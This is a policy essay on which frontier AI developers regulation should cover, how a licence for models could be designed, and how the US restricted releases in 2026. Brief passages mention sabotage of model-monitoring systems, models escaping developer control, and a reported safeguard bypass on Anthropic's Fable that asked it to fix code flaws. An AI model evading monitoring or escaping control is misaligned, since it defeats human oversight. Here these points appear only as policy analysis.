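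One objection to using training compute to decide which developers are covered is that it is a weak proxy for a model's capabilities. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Training compute is also getting harder to define. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, lawmakers must decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. They must also decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release.

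Rules about individual models would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's models. A capable model without knowledge of biological weapons might become dangerous when the company combines it with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a sound product risky. Product-by-product approval suits drugs better because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

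Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model when Newsom signed the law. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's framework did not have to cover GPT-5, even if OpenAI had trained another model above the threshold, whereas a rule for the whole company would have covered it.

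The main objection is that spending measures a company's size, not the danger of its models. A firm that spends $50 million could copy a dangerous ability that a larger rival developed at great expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that new dangers will probably appear first at the biggest spenders, and they count five to ten of these in the United States. This is plausible, but early detection at those companies would only give regulators some warning. If the same ability becomes cheap to develop a year later, smaller companies could build it without being covered by a rule limited to the biggest spenders.

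Companies could also manipulate a spending test. They could move research to an affiliate or argue that part of their budget pays for ordinary software. SB 53 addresses the first problem by adding affiliates' revenue, and a spending rule would need something similar. The sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human abilities across many tasks, and lawyers could argue at length about which aims were foreseeable. A spending test would also be hard to apply to foreign developers, since an American regulator can test a model sold in the United States more easily than it can inspect research accounts in China.

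The whole-company approach could also cover too many developers. A firm that spends $1 billion on mediocre models might face the same duties as a leading developer. Such a firm can afford to comply, though, so including it does less harm than missing a dangerous developer. The case for company-wide duties is strong where the danger lies in security, staff or internal use, but it is a weaker reason to make spending the only test of who is covered.

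### How the lines fail

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters of monitored chips and models below the threshold remain safe. More efficient training could make models below the threshold dangerous. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results from less compute by concentrating on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. By a rough estimate from limited data, new reasoning techniques could cut the compute needed for pretraining about tenfold with no loss of performance. Epoch AI expected compute to start rising again with GPT-6. Regulators could detect the problem by giving the same tests to models on both sides of the threshold. If models below it regularly match those above it, the threshold is too high.

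California and New York count the compute that a developer spends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly closes this gap. They do not count compute spent when people use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the AI Act's threshold also leaves it out. A model can use this compute to improve its answers, either by producing many and choosing the best or by reasoning for longer before replying. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough extra compute during use. To find such cases, evaluators can run the same model with small and large computing budgets and check whether dangerous abilities appear only with the larger one.

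*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model, in measures of performance. But a developer cannot know before release how much computing its users will buy, so a legal threshold based on training and inference compute together would be much less predictable than one based on training compute alone.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's outputs, is another reason training compute is an unreliable measure of ability. The original RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the final text has none. One sign of distillation would be a small model that performs far better than its training compute suggests. The stronger model's developer might also notice a customer collecting answers on an unusual scale. Neither sign is conclusive, because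 good engineering can also make a small model strong, and some customers have legitimate reasons to send millions of requests.

A revenue threshold can miss a company that doesn't need customers. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors could train a powerful model, use it only for its own research and earn nothing. SB 53 would still count it as a frontier developer, because that definition depends on training rather than release. But the laboratory would avoid the framework, the summaries of internal risks and the fines, all of which apply only above $500 million in revenue. A spending threshold would cover it, but only if someone knew about the spending. Chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts could reveal a large project, and SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. Spreading training across many sites would make detection harder. *Does Distributed Training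 Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a simulation in which 625 sites, each too small to fall under a proposed monitoring regime, could together match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B.

Rules that cover developers based on their models' measured capabilities target the danger most directly, but test results arrive late. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a law that applied only after a bad result would give developers a reason not to look for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. A poor test can also miss an ability that users discover within days of release. Regulators would notice that tests were failing in this way if outside researchers repeatedly found abilities that the developers' own tests had missed.

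Fixed compute thresholds also eventually cover too many companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. Many of these would be ordinary by then, and small firms would make some of them. The clearest sign that a threshold covered too many companies would be a register filling with developers whose models were years behind the best. SB 53 probably doesn't cover a small firm that only adapts someone else's frontier model, since its threshold is based on the compute the firm itself used.

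### Combining the criteria and keeping them current

Four invented companies show how the criteria work together. The spending column uses the $1 billion sample threshold.

| Company | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Spending above $1 billion | Dangerous ability | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Rich laboratory with no customers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Basic duties, no fines |
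| Small firm with a distilled model | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Small firm with an ordinary model in 2030 | Yes | No | No | No | Basic duties, no fines |

A law that requires a company to meet every criterion would spare the ordinary firm but miss the rich laboratory and the distiller, while one that requires any single criterion would cover all four. A better design would use different criteria for different duties. The law could require companies with high compute or high spending to register and test their models, then use the results to determine whether heavier duties apply. Because the duty to test would not depend on a bad result, a company could not avoid it by choosing not to look for one. Ansari likewise regards training compute as a useful first screen that is not sufficient on its own.

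The distiller would still escape the rules unless a regulator could designate individual companies or models. The AI Act allows this for models below its compute threshold. Such a power needs stated grounds and a right of appeal, because a small firm cannot tell in advance from a simple number whether the rules will apply to it.

The numbers also need regular revision. Epoch AI's median projection has the compute of the largest training runs growing 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 21 times as much compute by the time a legislature revisited its threshold two years later. An agency could act sooner, and the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold through secondary legislation. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy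 and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office can write rules to implement its law and recommend amendments. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

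An agency with this power could extend its own reach, or give way to companies that lobby for a higher threshold. A legislature can limit both risks by setting upper and lower limits on the thresholds and requiring the agency to publish its evidence. SB 53's criteria for the annual review are a good start. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether they are covered. To give developers that advance knowledge, a revised compute threshold should apply only to training runs that begin after a notice period.

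## Designing a licence

Once a law has settled which developers it covers, a licensing scheme must define what they need permission for and what they must show to get it. It also needs a decision-maker, a deadline, and rules for withdrawing permission. If the authority can examine a model but cannot refuse its release, the scheme is a duty to test rather than a licence, however strict the examination.

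### What needs permission

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) identifies three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres it provides to OpenAI, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A deployment licence alone would come too late to prevent some dangers, because a spy could steal a model before its developer applied to release it.

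A government could also license the company. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in a framework published in September 2023. Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. A company licence suits dangers such as weak security or bad management, but the regulator learns little from it about whether the next model will be safe. The regulator can test a finished model before granting a release licence, but it must decide on a training licence before that model exists.

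*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that a national regulator license large data centres and training runs, so that developers would need permission before training begins. It would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, instead proposes licences for systems with high-risk uses, mainly to prevent discrimination, manipulation and other unfair treatment.

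Proposals in 2026 also moved towards controlling models earlier. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. In November, Amodei extended the proposal to training and to use inside the company. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the result as close to a licence to train. The extension makes sense because a model can escape its developer's control, or a thief can copy it, before any customer sees it.

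A government can also license evaluators. Under one of Amodei's options, the government would authorise and inspect private organisations, which would test the models. The government would have to assess perhaps a dozen evaluators instead of every model, but it would depend heavily on their judgement.

### The standard and the evidence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments, companies and outside experts develop safety standards together. A developer would assess whether its model has dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, and outside experts would check the assessment. Depending on the results, the model could be released without restrictions, released with safeguards or not released.

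More recent proposals define the pass mark in a phrase. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would let an agency act when an assessment finds "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. Amodei's November plan refers to "an unacceptable risk to the public". The bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

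None of these phrases gives a number, and the number matters. In an invented case, releasing a model now instead of a year later is worth $2 billion to society, but the release might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, release is worthwhile only if:

*p* × $1,000 billion < $2 billion, so *p* < 0.002

The regulator would have to distinguish a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, which it should approve, from one with a 1 in 100 chance, which it should refuse. No existing test can measure such a risk precisely enough to do this.

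The burden of proof therefore decides many cases. A model that nobody can assess stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, but goes on sale if the government must prove it dangerous. Malgieri and Pasquale put the burden on developers by proposing that a high-risk system be unlawful until its developer has justified it. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, put the burden on the government. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

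A law can make the evidence easier to judge by setting rules for how evaluators gather it. Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report without redactions, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The agency could act if the evaluator had too little time or access, even if nobody had found a dangerous ability. That standard is easier to apply than "significant risk", because a regulator can check how much time and access the evaluator had.

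### What aviation and drug regulators can rely on

Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Licensing works in those industries partly because there are agreed tests, the product is stable, and regulators can estimate how often it fails.

AI evaluators have no test for loss of control equivalent to those used for aircraft and drugs. An aircraft maker knows what load a wing must carry before building it. US rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds. For a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants controlled trials that compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not. Companies argue with the FDA about results but rarely need to argue about whether a controlled trial is a sensible test. In 2024, Smith described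 the science of AI evaluation as "very much in its infancy". Lifland still thought in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 2026) that contested judgement calls about blocking models would be unavoidable.

A pill also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model's training, instructions, tools or safeguards within days, and each change could affect the risk. Aviation rules offer a partial solution. A small change to an approved design needs little review, while a major one needs a new or amended certificate. Anthropic draws a similar line for its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. A developer would have to publish a new card if a model was materially more capable in a dangerous area, or had materially weaker safeguards, than the developer's earlier models. The developer would still need to notice that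 a change was material.

The failure rate is the hardest part to copy. Aviation regulators accept a catastrophic system failure only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. No prototype is flown for that long, so engineers combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and its safeguards may not be independent, because a trick that gets past the model's own training may also get past the filter that checks its answers.

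Testing the whole model gives only a weak guarantee. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* test conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean tests, an evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean conversations, the rate could still be up to about 3 dangerous answers per million. With 100 million conversations a day, that could mean 300 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but attackers look for unusual ones.

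An AI regulator could still catch a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of ten, but it could not certify that a catastrophe was as unlikely as the failure of an airliner's systems. A statute that required such a certificate would tend to produce either false certificates or a permanent refusal to grant licences.

### Who decides, and what happens when time runs out

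Smith considers three possible homes for an American licensing body. The Department of Commerce has experience with export controls and AI testing. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories and knowledge of nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to start from nothing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the testing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of Commerce. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would give it to Energy. Who would run the tests was also disputed in the September Senate talks.

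If private evaluators do the testing, companies may choose the most lenient. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would give evaluators much less reason to please the companies they examine.

A deadline protects the developer from an agency that never answers, but the law also has to settle what happens when the agency misses the deadline. OpenAI would let the developer release the model without penalty, even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or hardware. A government could then weaken the scheme without repealing it by underfunding CAISI, and several developers could weaken it by submitting models in the same week.

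American drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 act, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. While the company gathered more data, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so that a new drug could be sold only if the FDA approved it.

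A rule that a missed deadline counts as refusal has the opposite weakness, because an understaffed agency would block safe models. As a compromise, the law could allow release to a limited group of customers after a missed deadline and let the agency ask a court for more time before general release. Under any of these rules, the review period should start only when the application is complete. Otherwise, a developer could use it up by withholding data.

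### How long a 90-day review delays a developer

Suppose a developer takes 90 days to build a model and each review takes another 90. If the developer can build the next model during the review, every release comes 90 days late, but it still releases four models a year. If it must wait for the review to end before starting the next model, it releases one every 180 days. The table counts days from the start of work on the first model.

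| Model | No review | Reviews overlap with development | Next model waits for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 270 | Day 360 |
| Third | Day 270 | Day 360 | Day 540 |
| Fourth | Day 360 | Day 450 | Day 720 |

The delay stays at 90 days with overlap, but without it the delay grows by 90 days with each model and reaches 360 days by the fourth. In general, a review of *R* days delays the *n*th model by *R* days with overlap and by *nR* days without it.

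Overlap also requires a regulator that can review models as fast as developers submit them. If a review takes 120 days, the agency has only one team, and a developer submits a new model every 90 days, the first model comes out 120 days late, the second 150 and the third 180. With five developers on that schedule, the agency would need five teams even if every review took only 90 days. Staffing therefore affects the delay as much as the number of days in the statute.

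Amodei's November plan falls between the two cases. A company could keep training, but for perhaps 60 to 90 days it could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. This is meant to stop AI from building its successors faster than people can follow. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was modest because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

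Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on a model of a process nobody has yet observed. But both forecasts suggest that such a wait would gain months, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and pressure from investors.

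The law must also define when the wait begins. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes starting the wait when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of one checkpoint. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. It could continue training, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

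### Conditions, withdrawal and appeal

A regulator can approve a model with conditions. Smith proposes that licensees protect their weights from hackers and disloyal staff, test models at intervals during training, and monitor how people use them after release. A first licence might also limit the model to selected customers and allow wider access only after some months without a serious incident.

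Withdrawing a licence is harder than refusing one, because hospitals and businesses may already depend on the model. Anthropic would give the agency a range of remedies: fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the fault and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban on new releases gives the developer a strong reason to fix the problem without cutting off existing customers, but it would not help if the danger came from a model already on sale.

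The appeal process determines who suffers from delay. If the agency can issue an order itself, the developer must stop selling the model while it appeals. A wrongful six-month ban could cost the developer billions of dollars even if it won. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to sue, so a dangerous model could stay on sale until the court ruled. Anthropic suggests faster lawsuits or temporary orders for imminent dangers. The orders would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Temporary orders are better for catastrophic risks, because a developer can recover from a short, mistaken ban more easily than the public can from a catastrophe.

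A licence should not protect its holder from lawsuits, because the regulator may have missed a fault that the developer knew about. Amodei argues that a company that complies with AI legislation should still pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The proposals compared

The table lists the proposals in order of publication. In the third column, "evidence" includes the practices a developer must maintain.

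| Proposal | What it covers | Standard and evidence | Who decides | Power to stop a model, deadline and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Deployment and potentially development | Agreed safety standards; risk assessment and outside scrutiny | Supervisory or licensing authority | Authority could penalise breaches or refuse a licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | Risk management, testing, data governance and incident reports | New independent body | Body could audit applicants and withhold a licence |
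| Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024 | High-risk systems | Developer justifies the system as fair, accurate and lawful | Public regulator | Unlawful until licensed |
| ControlAI, 2024 | Large training runs and data centres | Limits on compute and bans on certain dangerous abilities | National AI regulator | Regulator could refuse; superintelligence banned |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Deployment of models above 10^26 operations | Developer takes part in federal tests; no pass mark | Department of Energy | No deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
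| OpenAI, June 2026 | Public release of the most capable models | Evaluation of abilities and safeguards | CAISI advises; developer decides | No power to block; release allowed if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Large developers' models above 10^25 operations | Risk reports and independent evaluation in four areas of risk | Agency, possibly through a court | Bans on new releases, limits on existing ones; fast court review |
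| Senate draft, September 2026 | Most advanced models | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Federal government | Could block release; challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Frontier models | Imminent catastrophic risk; evaluators need no licence | Court, at the government's request | Blocked only if the government proves its case |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Release, training and internal use | Risk assessments and tests by agencies or licensed evaluators | Government, through a defined process | Could block all three; 60 to 90 day wait before use in AI research |

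OpenAI's blueprint is the clearest example of mandatory testing without a licence. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. Ignoring the findings could embarrass the company, but it could still release the model. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to cooperate but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests.

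Anthropic's June framework gives the government more power, but it does not require permission before each release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which might be almost six months old, so a dangerous new model could reach customers before an evaluator had assessed it. To intervene, the agency would need an adverse finding from the developer or evaluator, or a procedural fault such as a missing report or an unqualified evaluator. Its own view of the risk would not be enough. This protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but if a competent evaluator underestimated the danger, the agency would have no grounds to intervene.

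The October bill was weaker than the June framework on blocking power and evaluators. Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording on overriding state laws. The Senate draft had no public text when Stan described it, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

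### Objections and replies

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments have the experts to run a licensing scheme. This is a serious concern, because a licensor that can't understand the evidence will approve whatever the best-funded applicant submits. OpenAI proposes flexible hiring rules, competitive pay and temporary government posts for AI researchers, and would require evaluations only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But it sets no date, so the scheme could be delayed indefinitely if CAISI remained weak. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that OpenAI describes how state law would be overridden in much more detail than the measurement methods and institutions the rest of its proposal depends on. A legislature could instead set a date for mandatory testing and fund the agency in the same act, then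 add the power to refuse licences once the tests had proved reliable.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell compare regulating frontier AI with approving drugs. They argue that frontier AI is hard to define as a product, that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of its harms, and that the risk can spread beyond the original product and user. Responsibility is also divided, as with the recruitment tool, so a release licence for the developer would not control what a later company added. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they recommend that governments learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve testing methods. This supports a scheme that starts with compulsory tests and expands as the tests improve.

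A different criticism is that licensing would not work even with perfect tests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2023 essay that powerful models would become too cheap and widespread for licences to keep them from malicious users. They preferred to strengthen defences against attackers. They also warned that licences would concentrate the industry, so that many products would rely on the same few models and share their flaws.

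Licensing can still delay a dangerous ability if it first appears in expensive models, and the delay is useful if someone strengthens the defences in the meantime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines blocking power with measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and replacing insecure software. But if cheaper models acquire the same ability six months later, the licence will have delayed it by only six months. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing cannot replace defences, but they give less reason to reject it as a way of gaining time.

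Established companies might also use a licence to keep out competitors, or gain too much influence over the licensor. As an example of such influence, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Independent funding and random assignment of evaluators would reduce an AI developer's influence. High thresholds would help newcomers. Anthropic would exempt companies with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in research spending. However, high thresholds would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

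Anyone can download an open-weight model. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but even a better agency could not recall millions of downloaded copies. Users can also remove the safeguards on which the approval depended. A release licence for an open-weight model should therefore require tests of the model without its safeguards, and the regulator should treat the decision to approve release as permanent. These rules would be stricter than those for closed models, and they would fall on developers whose openness helps outside researchers. A national licence also could not stop a foreign company from publishing weights, although it could bar domestic cloud companies from offering the model.

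In the United States, a developer could argue that a licence violates the right to free speech. American courts are suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled against a licensing rule for the export of encryption software, holding that source code can be speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The government can reply that a licence restricts what a model does, such as designing a pathogen, and not the ideas it expresses. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

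If they are, the details of the procedure could determine whether courts uphold a licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly, carry the burden of proof and impose only a brief restraint before a judge decided. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue fits these conditions well, but a rule that treats a missed deadline as refusal does not.

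A president could also abuse the power to block models by punishing a company that had criticised the administration or by favouring a political ally. Anthropic's safeguards include a fixed list of grounds for blocking a model, equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities and fast judicial review. These would make abuse harder to hide, though a vague standard such as "significant risk" would still leave room for it. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

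The government can also restrict models without a licensing law, as it did with export controls in June 2026. A licensing statute could protect developers better than current law does if it listed the grounds for restricting a model, gave developers a right of appeal, and limited the use of older powers for the same purpose.

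## Running pre-release approval: the United States and China

None of those American licensing proposals has become law, but two governments have already decided whether particular AI models could reach the public. In the summer of 2026, the United States did so case by case, through export law and informal requests. China has run a registration scheme since 2023, mainly to control the content chatbots produce.

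### The executive order of 2 June

The American episode began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

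The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The order set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before everyone else.

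Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. A third provides that the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

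The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside it.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version on general sale. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, withdrawing a product that had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

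The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department write to a single company to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

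Commerce had never used these powers in this way. It had treated model weights as controlled technology, but not a model itself. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that a bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A rule about the intelligence services of certain countries is also a weak basis for a ban on all foreigners.

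The stated danger was misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration (Anthropic, 2026). If that is right, the order did little to reduce the hacking ability available worldwide. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check it.

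Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases, because every known safeguard has some narrow weakness. This objection to the standard is strong even if the government was right to worry about Fable. A regulator needs to assess how much dangerous help a bypass provides, since the existence of one does not distinguish one model from another.

The decision was difficult to challenge in court because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers.

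Negotiation produced results sooner. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending controls that had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a filter that blocks the reported behaviour. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it had also offered officials more access to future models before release.

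### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public release to give the model only to partners the government approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

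OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners received access and that Altman told employees the government was approving customers one at a time. The administration cited security concerns but no statute, and it published no test that the model had to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk under OpenAI's own standard. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

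OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a "short-term step" and argued that it should not become the default because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's AI standards body evaluated the models, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026). Altman also negotiated with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared the general release on 7 July. That was 11 days after the preview began, and the public got the model on 9 July.

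OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. It could have refused the request and released the model, but the government had forced a competitor to withdraw a model two weeks earlier.

### The unpublished framework

The framework that the June order called for was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials discussed it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) described an arrangement that still looked unsettled. Participants were discussing whether they needed another meeting, and Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, shared responsibility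 for the work.

The framework exempts open-weight models for now, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares American open-weight developers a review that their Chinese competitors would avoid. But review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward.

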